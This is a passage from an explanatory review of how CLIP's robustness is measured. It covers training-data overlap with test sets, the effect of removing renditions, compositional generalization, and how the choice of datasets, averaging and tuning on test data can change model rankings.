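They then removed LAION's advantage by finding each test image's nearest neighbor in ImageNet and deleting every LAION image that was closer to the test image. For example, if the ImageNet image most similar to a sketch of a dalmatian has a similarity of 0.6, this deletes every LAION image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6, including near-copies and close variations. Afterwards, the test set was no closer to LAION than to ImageNet.

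The team added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M so that both sets had the same nearest neighbors, and trained a ViT-B/32 on each version.

| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
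| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Without close matches to six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, much less than the researchers had expected. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet should get only about 14% of the sketches right, but the CLIP model trained without the close matches still got 44.8%. The researchers concluded that CLIP's performance doesn't come mainly from close matches, and that the scale and diversity of its training data help it learn more general features.

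In the same table, removing training images that resembled ImageNet-Sketch lowered the score on ImageNet-R as much as removing those that resembled ImageNet-R itself. This is partly because ImageNet-R includes images from ImageNet-Sketch. But it also suggests that drawings of one thing help CLIP recognize drawings of another, and the pruning had left most of LAION's drawings in place.

The researchers acknowledged this limit. They had removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test sketches of dogs, but sketches of other animals remained. To remove every sketch, they would have needed a classifier that could recognize the style, and they weren't sure what should count as a sketch. A tattoo might, for instance, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

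Another possible weakness is that the team used a CLIP encoder to measure image similarity. They repeated the calculation with a larger CLIP encoder, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set, so the choice between these encoders matters little. However, both are CLIP models and could misjudge similarity in the same ways.

A side experiment shows how much a test score can depend on the selection of training data. The team kept only the 100 million LAION images closest to six ImageNet test sets. A model trained on them averaged 50.7% on those tests, almost the same as the 51.1% from a model trained on all of LAION-400M. A different set of 100 million images, which other researchers had selected without looking at the tests, gave only 43.7%. The first set is useful for research, but scores on those six tests don't show how well a model trained on it would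 do if its training data had been chosen independently of the tests.

### Removing a whole style

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built the style classifier that the earlier study lacked. One annotator labeled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The team used 13,000 of these to train classifiers and the rest to choose between classifiers and test them. Two more annotators relabeled the 3,000 test images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

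The team wanted a training set with as few renditions as possible, even if that meant throwing away many good photographs. So they set the classifier's cut-off such that 98% of the validation images it accepted as natural were natural. At that setting, the classifier found only 41% of the natural images. From LAION-200M, it selected 57 million images, which the team called LAION-Natural.

They also used their classifiers to check the 2023 experiment. Even after close matches to all six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before. The model that did so well on sketches had therefore still trained on more than 11 million renditions.

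To measure the effect of renditions, the team trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 model on each of four training sets of equal size. They tested the models on the usual datasets, with images in the wrong style removed. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Training set, 57 million images | Five sets of photographs | Seven sets of renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
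| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The team divided each LAION-Natural model's score by the score of the model trained on random LAION images. On photographs, the ratio is 39.7 / 37.0 = 1.07, so the model trained only on natural images did slightly better. On renditions, the ratio is 17.8 / 39.6 = 0.45, so removing renditions from the training data reduced accuracy by more than half.

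The filter did not simply select worse training data, because that would have lowered accuracy on photographs too. It removed ambiguous images as well as clear renditions, but in the mixed training sets, adding back only the clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

This qualifies the 2023 result, because although CLIP doesn't need close matches to the test sketches, it does need drawings of some kind to reach its usual accuracy. The model trained on LAION-Natural matched the effective robustness of ordinary LAION models on shifted photographs, but on renditions its effective robustness was much closer to that of ImageNet classifiers. Much of the apparent robustness to an unfamiliar style therefore came from training on that style.

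Some ability did carry over from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, which is 0.5% or less on each of these datasets. The team also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But some of the 17.8% may come from renditions that the filter missed. If just 1% of LAION-Natural were renditions, it would contain over half a million of them.

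The experiment has other limits:

- OpenAI's training set was seven times larger than LAION-Natural, and newer encoders have trained on billions of pairs. The ratio for renditions stayed around 0.4 as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so the team expects the result to hold at larger sizes. They tested only one size of model, however.
- The classifier found fewer than half of the natural images, and those it found may not be typical. The team didn't check whether the filter favored some kinds of object. If photographs of a particular class were scarce in LAION-Natural, the model might do badly on drawings of that class for a reason unrelated to style.
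- The experiment covers only the shift from photographs to renditions. The same method could work for any style that people can label consistently. It would be hard to apply to ImageNet-A, whose images have a classifier's mistakes in common rather than a look.

### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

A drawing of a dog can be unfamiliar to a model because the model has never seen a drawing, or because it has seen drawings of cats and photographs of dogs but no drawings of dogs. Researchers call success in the first case domain generalization and success in the second compositional generalization. The 2023 pruning left many drawings in the training data, so it couldn't separate the two kinds of generalization.

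In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) deliberately created both situations. They began with captioned images that were mostly photographs, then added pictures from selected DomainNet styles and classes while keeping the total size about the same. They tested every model on sketches of the same fixed group of classes, but allowed any DomainNet class as an answer.

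| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
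| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles to the training photographs raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the model had seen no sketches from DomainNet. So CLIP can generalize to a style outside its training set, at least when the set includes related styles. Line drawings have a lot in common with clipart, so the sketches were closer to this model's training data than to LAION-Natural.

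Surprisingly, adding sketches of some DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected the model was learning that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. Those classes were on the label list, so the model could wrongly predict them. To test this, the team trained with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that weren't on the list. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes.

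This may explain why the 2023 model did so well on sketches. It had seen photographs of the tested classes and drawings of many other things, and may have combined the two. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but say it needs further analysis. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had also seen drawings of the tested classes. It probably had, because the 2023 rule deleted only drawings very similar to a test image.

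Compositional generalization failed almost completely on DomainNet's Quickdraw doodles. One model was trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes. It correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from the classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the other classes, where guessing would give 0.3%. The researchers first suspected the captions, half of which named the style, but removing the style from every caption lowered accuracy on those other classes to 0.7%.

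They then compared the model's internal processing of the same class in different styles. Doodles shared fewer important neurons with the other styles, and their intermediate representations were less similar. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to process doodles separately, so it couldn't use what it knew from photographs to recognize a new class of doodle. The evidence fits this explanation, but they didn't change the internal processing to see whether accuracy would improve.

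The study also complicates Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions contribute little to robustness. When Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on more styles, the classifiers also became more robust, but CLIP consistently did better, perhaps because its captions contain more information than labels. Both groups concluded that the training images matter a great deal.

All these models are small by current standards, with training sets of about half a million to ten million images, and the captions for the DomainNet pictures came from templates. The pattern was similar for three base datasets, three types of image encoder and SigLIP's loss. But the exact percentages probably wouldn't hold for a model trained on billions of ordinary captions.

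### Splitting a test set without retraining

Experiments like these take a lot of computing. The 2024 study alone trained about 28 CLIP models, which took roughly 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. An approach that needs less computing is to leave the training data unchanged and divide the test images by how well the model already handles them.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) did this for five datasets from DomainBed, a collection for testing fine-tuning methods. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or wildlife pictures from different cameras. Researchers fine-tune a model on all but one domain and test it on the one left out. Most recent methods start from CLIP, so the domain left out of fine-tuning may still have been in the pre-training data.

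The team first tried the nearest-neighbor measure from the 2023 study, but a test image's similarity to the closest LAION-400M image only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify the test image correctly. The alignment score, their term for the cosine similarity between the image and the name of its correct class before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Fine-tuned models got nearly all the images with high scores right and nearly all those with very low scores wrong.

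They discarded images with scores below 0.15, because many had the wrong label, and those above 0.4, because they often contained text related to the class name. They split the rest at 0.21, calling the higher group "in-pretraining" and the lower group "out-of-pretraining". The table shows average accuracy across the five datasets. CLIPood, the best single method on both groups, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP.

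| Model | "In-pretraining" | "Out-of-pretraining" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 points |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 points |
| Model also trained on the tested domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP has already learned and are poor at learning new features that transfer. The split is useful for testing this because a single average would hide how badly the methods do on the second group.

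The names of the groups are misleading, however, because the team grouped images by alignment score rather than by searching the pre-training data. An image can have a low score even if LAION contains many similar pictures, for instance because their captions never used the class name. The researchers also found that scores tended to be lower when the object was small. Like the distances used to check LAION-C, the alignment score describes how a CLIP model represents an image, not what the model trained on.

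The gap between the groups also comes partly from how the images were split. Zero-shot CLIP is more likely to misclassify an image that has low similarity to its correct class name. The team chose the 0.21 threshold because accuracy began to rise sharply there, which widens the gap further. Even the model trained on the tested domain did 15.2 points worse on the second group, so many of those images are simply harder.

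The clearest failure is on TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera dataset. In its "out-of-pretraining" group, CLIPood got 19.9% right after fine-tuning on pictures from other cameras, while the model that had also trained on the tested cameras got 83.2%. Most of these animals are therefore recognizable, so bad labels or impossible pictures can't be the main cause of CLIPood's low score. But we can't tell from these results whether LAION lacked similar wildlife pictures or included them with unhelpful captions.

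## How the choice of datasets changes the verdict

Two studies can test the same CLIP models correctly and still disagree about how robust the models are, because they used different datasets or combined the scores differently. A single dataset is sometimes enough to reverse a ranking.

### What an unweighted average does

Most papers that test models on many datasets report the mean of the scores, which gives every dataset the same weight. *DataComp* (2023) averages 38 tests, including KITTI with 711 images and ImageNet with 50,000, so one KITTI image counts as much as about 70 ImageNet images. The average also mixes different measures. Most of the tests use accuracy, but iWildCam uses an F1 score and fMoW uses accuracy in the worst region. One of the six "distribution shift" scores is accuracy on ImageNet-O, whose images are supposed to have no correct label.

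Equal weight doesn't mean equal influence on the ranking. If dᵢ is the difference between two models on dataset i, the difference between their averages over k datasets is

Δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

A dataset on which models differ by 20 points can therefore outweigh several on which they differ by two. The scores in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Dataset (invented scores) | Model A | Model B |
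|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90% | 88% |
| Cars | 70% | 67% |
| Food | 86% | 85% |
| Textures | 48% | 46% |
| EuroSAT | 40% | 60% |
| Average of all five | 66.8% | 69.2% |
| Average without EuroSAT | 73.5% | 71.5% |

Model A is better on four datasets out of five, but Model B has the higher average. Dropping EuroSAT reverses the order.

The same thing happens in real results. In the 2026 comparison of test-time adaptation methods by Huang and colleagues, TDA averages 66.5% over ten transfer datasets and DPE averages 66.1%. DPE is ahead on seven of the ten, ties on Flowers102, and trails by 0.06 points on Pets and 17 points on EuroSAT. Without EuroSAT, DPE averages 69.3% and TDA averages 67.9%.

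Huang and colleagues observe that the five best methods on these datasets all keep a memory of earlier test images and beat every method that adjusts the model's parameters. But without EuroSAT, DPE, which adjusts parameters, rises from sixth place to third. The two best methods still use a memory, so the conclusion is much weaker but not wrong. EuroSAT affects the ranking this much because the methods' scores on it range from 35% to 58%, while on Food101 they all fall between 83% and 88%. Changing the class names can also move a EuroSAT score by ten points.

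Grouping the datasets before averaging can also change the methods' ranking. The table shows three methods from the same study. DeYO was designed for ordinary classifiers, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to CLIP.

| Method | Four natural shifts | Ten transfer datasets | ImageNet-C | Average of the three columns | Average of all 15 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
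| OnZeta | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% | 52.4% | 60.6% |

Each of the three methods scores best in one column. DeYO beats TPS if the three kinds of test count equally, but loses to it if the 15 test sets count equally. The right weights depend on whether the user expects blurred pictures, drawings or satellite images, and taking a plain average is an implicit choice of weights.

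### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample, so another sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. For accuracy p on n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies the formula to some of the test-set sizes that *DataComp* lists. DTD's 1,880 test images give a margin of error of about 2.2 points at 45% accuracy, and 50,000 images give about 0.4 points at 50% accuracy.

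| Test set | Images | Accuracy assumed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 711 | 25% | ±3.2 points |
| DTD | 1,880 | 45% | ±2.2 points |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 3,333 | 24% | ±1.4 points |
| EuroSAT | 5,400 | 50% | ±1.3 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 75% | ±0.5 points |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 50% | ±0.4 points |

These margins are for one model's score. Two models tested on the same images tend to get the same easy ones right and the same hard ones wrong, so the difference between their scores is usually more certain than the separate margins suggest. The margin on that difference depends on how many images only one of the models gets right. Suppose only Model A is right on 100 DTD images and only Model B is right on 70. A leads by 1.6 points, with a margin of about 1.4, so the lead is probably real. If the counts are 215 and 185, the lead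 is the same but the margin is 2.1, so the lead could easily be chance. Papers rarely report these counts, although anyone with both models' predictions can compute them in seconds.

Averaging reduces this kind of error. If ten datasets each have a margin of error of two points, their average has a margin of about 0.6. But that margin accounts only for which images happen to be in each dataset, not for the choice of datasets. Dropping EuroSAT changed the difference between DPE and TDA by almost two points, which a reader could not have predicted from any margin of error in the original table.

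Adding datasets also helps less when their scores rise and fall together. If every pair among k datasets has the same correlation r, and the scores vary equally, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Four ImageNet variants correlated at 0.9 would be worth about 1.1 independent tests. Ten datasets correlated at 0.3 would be worth 2.7.

### Whether ImageNet accuracy predicts the rest

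If all the datasets ranked models the same way, ImageNet alone would be enough. The strongest evidence that they do comes from *DataComp*, which reports a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average over all 38 tests for CLIP models trained on many different selections of web data.

That figure is high partly because ImageNet and six test sets derived from it make up almost a fifth of the average. The models also range from under 1% to 79% on ImageNet, and nearly any two sensible tests of vision will rank models similarly over a range that wide. Tests often rank models differently over a narrow range, which is what matters to someone choosing between two good models. This table compares four ways of filtering the same pool of 1.28 billion image-caption pairs.

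| Training pairs kept | ImageNet | VTAB tasks | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images resembling ImageNet's | 57.2% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Pairs that pass LAION's filter | 55.3% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| The 30% whose image and caption match best | 57.8% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Both resembling ImageNet's and matching best | 63.1% | 54.6% | 53.7% |

The filter that favors images like ImageNet's scores 1.9 points higher than LAION's filter on ImageNet but 2.5 points lower on the average. Adding it to the best-match filter raises the ImageNet score by 5.3 points but the average by only 0.8. If developers choose training data to suit a benchmark, we would expect that benchmark's score to rise faster than other scores, as it does here.

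Conversely, two models that look equal on ImageNet can differ on other datasets. A ViT-L/14 that *DataComp* trained on 400 million selected pairs beats OpenAI's CLIP of the same size by 0.8 points on ImageNet but by 5.5 on VTAB.

Correlations with individual datasets vary widely despite the 0.99 figure, and some are negative. Where the correlation is near zero, the scores are often near chance. On five tests (two based on CLEVR, two on tumor slides, and KITTI), every model did about as well as guessing. The organizers kept these five because they found that leaving them out made no important difference to the results. But including them shrinks the differences between models' averages, so a model that is 3.8 points better on each of the other 33 tests is only 3.3 points better on the average of all 38.

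In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) argue that the usual transfer datasets give similar results to ImageNet because their images also come from the web. They checked the 12 datasets from Simon Kornblith's 2019 study, which OpenAI later used, and found that all 12 consist of web images, often collected through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They then chose six datasets whose images were made for a practical purpose and fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on each. The table covers the models that score above 70% on ImageNet. A slope of 0.29 means that a 10-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a 2.9-point gain on the other dataset.

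| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in cell images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Plant disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Land use | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A flat line can also mean that a task is already solved. That probably explains EuroSAT, since even an old ResNet-50 gets over 98% right after fine-tuning. It doesn't explain the eye-disease result, where there was still room to improve. Newer architectures that do better on ImageNet had barely raised the score, but changing the colors and geometry of the training images raised it by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians.

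These were fine-tuned ImageNet models, so the slopes don't carry over to zero-shot CLIP. On EuroSAT, for example, zero-shot models still differ by many points. The finding about image sources still applies, because CLIP also learned from the web. A collection of web photographs will tend to overstate how well CLIP does on pictures that weren't taken for the web.

### Averages that hide failing groups

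Even within one dataset, better models can score higher on average but do worse on a particular group of images. Models with higher accuracy on the reference data usually also score higher on the shifted data, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Many have taken this pattern as a sign that spurious features do little harm in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the pattern can come from mixing different kinds of images. Suppose a shifted test set has 7,000 ordinary images and 3,000 with misleading backgrounds. An older model correctly classifies 60% of the ordinary images and 50% of the misleading ones, or 57% overall. A newer model gets 80% and 40%, or 68% overall. Overall accuracy rises by 11 points even though accuracy on the misleading images falls by 10.

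Those numbers are invented, but the team developed a search method, OODSelect, that finds such groups in widely used benchmarks. In some cases the group made up over half of the standard test set. Like ImageNet-A, a selected group is weak evidence by itself, because a search through thousands of images will always find some on which good models happen to fail. It is more persuasive that the groups are "semantically coherent", meaning that their images share a recognizable subject or setting.

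*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, 2025) goes further and argues that the benchmarks are at fault. If a model has learned that animals on grass are cows, it will still score well on photos of cows in another country's pastures. Only a test set that breaks the link, with cows on sand or camels on grass, can show the harm. By this argument, a benchmark where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies line up well doesn't contain the shift it was meant to test. That may be too strong as a general rule, because accuracies on ImageNetV2 line up almost perfectly with those on ImageNet, yet it does well at its intended purpose of checking for overfitting. But the argument is a good reason not to cite a high ImageNetV2 score as evidence that CLIP ignores backgrounds.

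### Seven natural shifts or twenty-one tests

OpenAI's 2021 paper and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly opposite conclusions about zero-shot CLIP. The 2024 study used the same seven natural shifts as OpenAI and added three synthetic shifts and 11 kinds of attack. The synthetic shifts are ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P (sequences of slightly altered pictures) and Stylized ImageNet (photographs repainted in artistic styles). Ten of the attacks make tiny changes to the pixels, and the eleventh writes the name of a wrong class in several places on the picture.

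The team confirmed CLIP's advantage on the natural shifts. On everything else, CLIP averaged 11.8 points below ImageNet models with the same architecture, and the team concluded that CLIP has "a significant robustness drop". But the ImageNet models were already 14 to 17 points ahead on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a gap of 11.8 points on altered ones doesn't show that the alterations hurt CLIP more. The team also reported that effective robustness was comparable.

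The published scores for one architecture, ViT-B/32, show how much depends on the selection.

| Test | ImageNet model | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Average of the other five natural shifts | 58.0% | 53.1% |
| Average of all seven natural shifts | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet with wrong class names written on it | 75.0% | 45.1% |

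CLIP beats the ImageNet model by 1.5 points across the seven natural shifts, entirely because of the two sets of renditions. The ImageNet model gets more images right on each of the five sets of photographs and video frames. On those five, however, CLIP drops ten points from its own ImageNet score, while the ImageNet model drops 21.

CLIP is vulnerable to written words in an image by any measure. They lowered its accuracy by 18 points, compared with four for the ImageNet model. CLIP also did much worse than the ImageNet model under attacks that use only a model's outputs. Under one of these, NES, its accuracy fell to 41.0%, compared with 72.0% for the ImageNet model. Attacks with full access to the model reduced the accuracy of both almost to zero in most cases, so they are little help in judging which is more robust.

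Wang, Jia and colleagues suspect that CLIP's success on natural shifts comes partly from test images in its training data. When they removed test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, one of CLIP's sources, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet. This evidence is weak, because images with close matches on the web may be typical pictures that are easy to classify, and near-copies of ImageNetV2's images are rare in LAION-400M.

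The two studies agree about most of the facts. OpenAI tested how well CLIP handles pictures from other sources, and the later team also tested how well it handles deliberate interference. Their datasets lead to different verdicts on whether CLIP is robust because robustness to pictures from other sources doesn't imply robustness to interference.

### Fine-tuning on one variant and testing on the rest

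Most studies of fine-tuning use ImageNet for training and its variants for testing. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, rotate the roles. They take eight sets: ImageNetV2, -A, -R, -Sketch, -C, ObjectNet, and two computer-altered versions called ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. They fine-tune a model on one of the eight, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each set. The score for fine-tuning on set i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

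RIᵢ = (1/7) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ [accuracy on j after − accuracy on j before]

The table gives the mean of the eight scores, in percentage points, for ViT-B/16 models. All of them had been trained on ImageNet before the experiment, including those that started as CLIP models. WiSE-FT blends the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear probe | WiSE-FT |
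|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

The two CLIP models were the best of the four before fine-tuning and the worst after it. Before fine-tuning, they averaged about 60% on the eight sets, against a little over 40% for the ImageNet model. Their fall to last place was surprising given earlier studies, in which fitting CLIP to ImageNet lowered its scores on the shifted sets only slightly.

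Hwang and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the small size of the fine-tuning sets. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, while ImageNet-A has 7,500 and ImageNetV2 has 10,000. Accuracy also collapsed when they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small parts of ImageNet's training set, and changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't prevent it. Fine-tuning on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs had a similar effect, so the unusual style of the sketches and cartoons isn't the cause. Contrastive training doesn't seem to be the cause either, since CLIP models trained on 12 million and 15 million pairs lost only 7.1 and 2.6 points, while OpenAI's model of the same type lost 24.1.

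The choice of datasets also affects the small numbers in the table. ImageNet-C, -Cartoon and -Drawing all contain altered versions of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on ImageNet-C raised its accuracy by 26 points on ImageNet-Cartoon and 31 on ImageNet-Drawing, but lowered it on ImageNetV2, -A, -R and -Sketch. The model had presumably memorized the photographs. Without fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet model's gain drops from 1.3 points to 0.6. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also share images. Shared images couldn't produce a 38-point fall, but because of them we can't use the benchmark to tell which of two good fine-tuning methods is slightly better.

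### False differences

A model's score can also rise without the model improving if its developers use test scores to choose settings. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.5 points too high. A paper that compares this score with a baseline tested only once will report an improvement that is due to chance.

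The choice of settings can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Huang and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate moved accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT, which adjusts the prompt for each test image, and 7.1 points for TPS. The two methods are 3.1 points apart on the natural shifts. If one team tunes the learning rate on the test set and another uses the default, that difference could easily determine which method scores higher.

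Before CLIP existed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) similarly found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that ordinary training did as well as specialized methods when all were tested under the same conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, included seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. They argue that a method for unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its own settings, since nobody has labels for data they haven't seen yet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that test information can still leak in under DomainBed's rules, because the definition of an "unseen" domain doesn't mention pre-training data. This is a large omission for CLIP, since most of what it has learned comes from pre-training.

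Holding back some data for tuning helps only if there is enough of it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose between corrected classifiers using validation images from each group, such as people with an unusual combination of traits. Some groups had as few as two images. A classifier that guesses between two classes will label both images correctly a quarter of the time, so among 20 settings that do no better than guessing, about five should look perfect on such a group. Validation scores were consistently too high, and on one set of portraits the setting that scored best was the wrong one.

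Random label errors lower every score and shrink the gaps between models, so they are more likely to hide real differences than create false ones. Errors that follow a pattern, as with DTD's overlapping adjectives, can bias the comparison. A method that trains on 16 labeled images per class can learn which of two correct labels the annotators tended to choose, while zero-shot CLIP can't, so some of the method's gain may come from this.

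No way of choosing prompts is entirely fair. *DataComp* uses OpenAI's templates wherever it can, to avoid tuning them to particular models, and reuses the MNIST templates for SVHN. Every model gets the same wording, but that wording suits models trained on captions like OpenAI's. Letting each team write its own prompts removes that bias but encourages teams to tune prompts to their models. Prompts can also change how robust a model appears. Wang, Jia and colleagues searched automatically for better prompts, which raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.6 points but lowered it on ImageNet-R by 1.0. The gap between photographs and renditions therefore changed by 3.6 points with the same image encoder.

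### Broad collections or small diagnostic sets

Supporters of broad collections can point out that nobody knows in advance what people will use a general model for. A model that does well on 38 varied tests is a safer choice than one that does well on three, and it's harder to tune a model to all 38. Broad collections can also reveal unexpected problems, such as RemoteCLIP's poor score on EuroSAT. The results in *DataComp*, which included five useless tests, suggest that an average over many tests can still be useful when a few of them are bad.

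Small diagnostic datasets are useful because developers can't work out what to fix from a single average. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet models on ten visual factors, after accounting for overall accuracy. They used ImageNet-X, a set of labels that Idrissi and colleagued had added to ImageNet's validation photographs. CLIP coped better with unusual shapes, textures and colors, with objects that look smaller or larger than usual, and with unusual members of a class. It was less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. CLIP models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's data, but did worse on backgrounds and poses. For a buyer who needs to recognize partly hidden objects, these results are more useful than an average over 38 datasets.

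CLIP is weak on poses in ImageNet-X but does well on ObjectNet, possibly because the two tests measure different things. ObjectNet varies rooms and camera angles as well as poses, while ImageNet-X labels whatever is unusual about an ordinary web photograph. The pose label describes the weakness clearly, but CLIP may not show the same weakness on other pictures.

Existing datasets can also supply diagnostic tests. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) looked in the 11 prompt-learning datasets for spurious attributes, such as the plate under a cake. The share of images with at least one ranged from 43% in DTD to 74% in Pets. It then tested models on a "counter group" of images without those attributes. This takes far less work than collecting new photographs, but the result depends on which attributes someone judges to be spurious.

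Chance affects accuracy more when it is measured on a small group of images. *DataComp* includes GeoDE, a set of 12,488 photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, and counts only the accuracy in the worst region. If the regions are equal in size, each has about 2,100 images, and at 85% accuracy the margin of error is 1.5 points. The lowest of six uncertain scores also tends to be below the true accuracy in the worst region. A worst-group score can reveal a failure that an average would hide, but it needs a larger test set to rank two models with similar accuracy.
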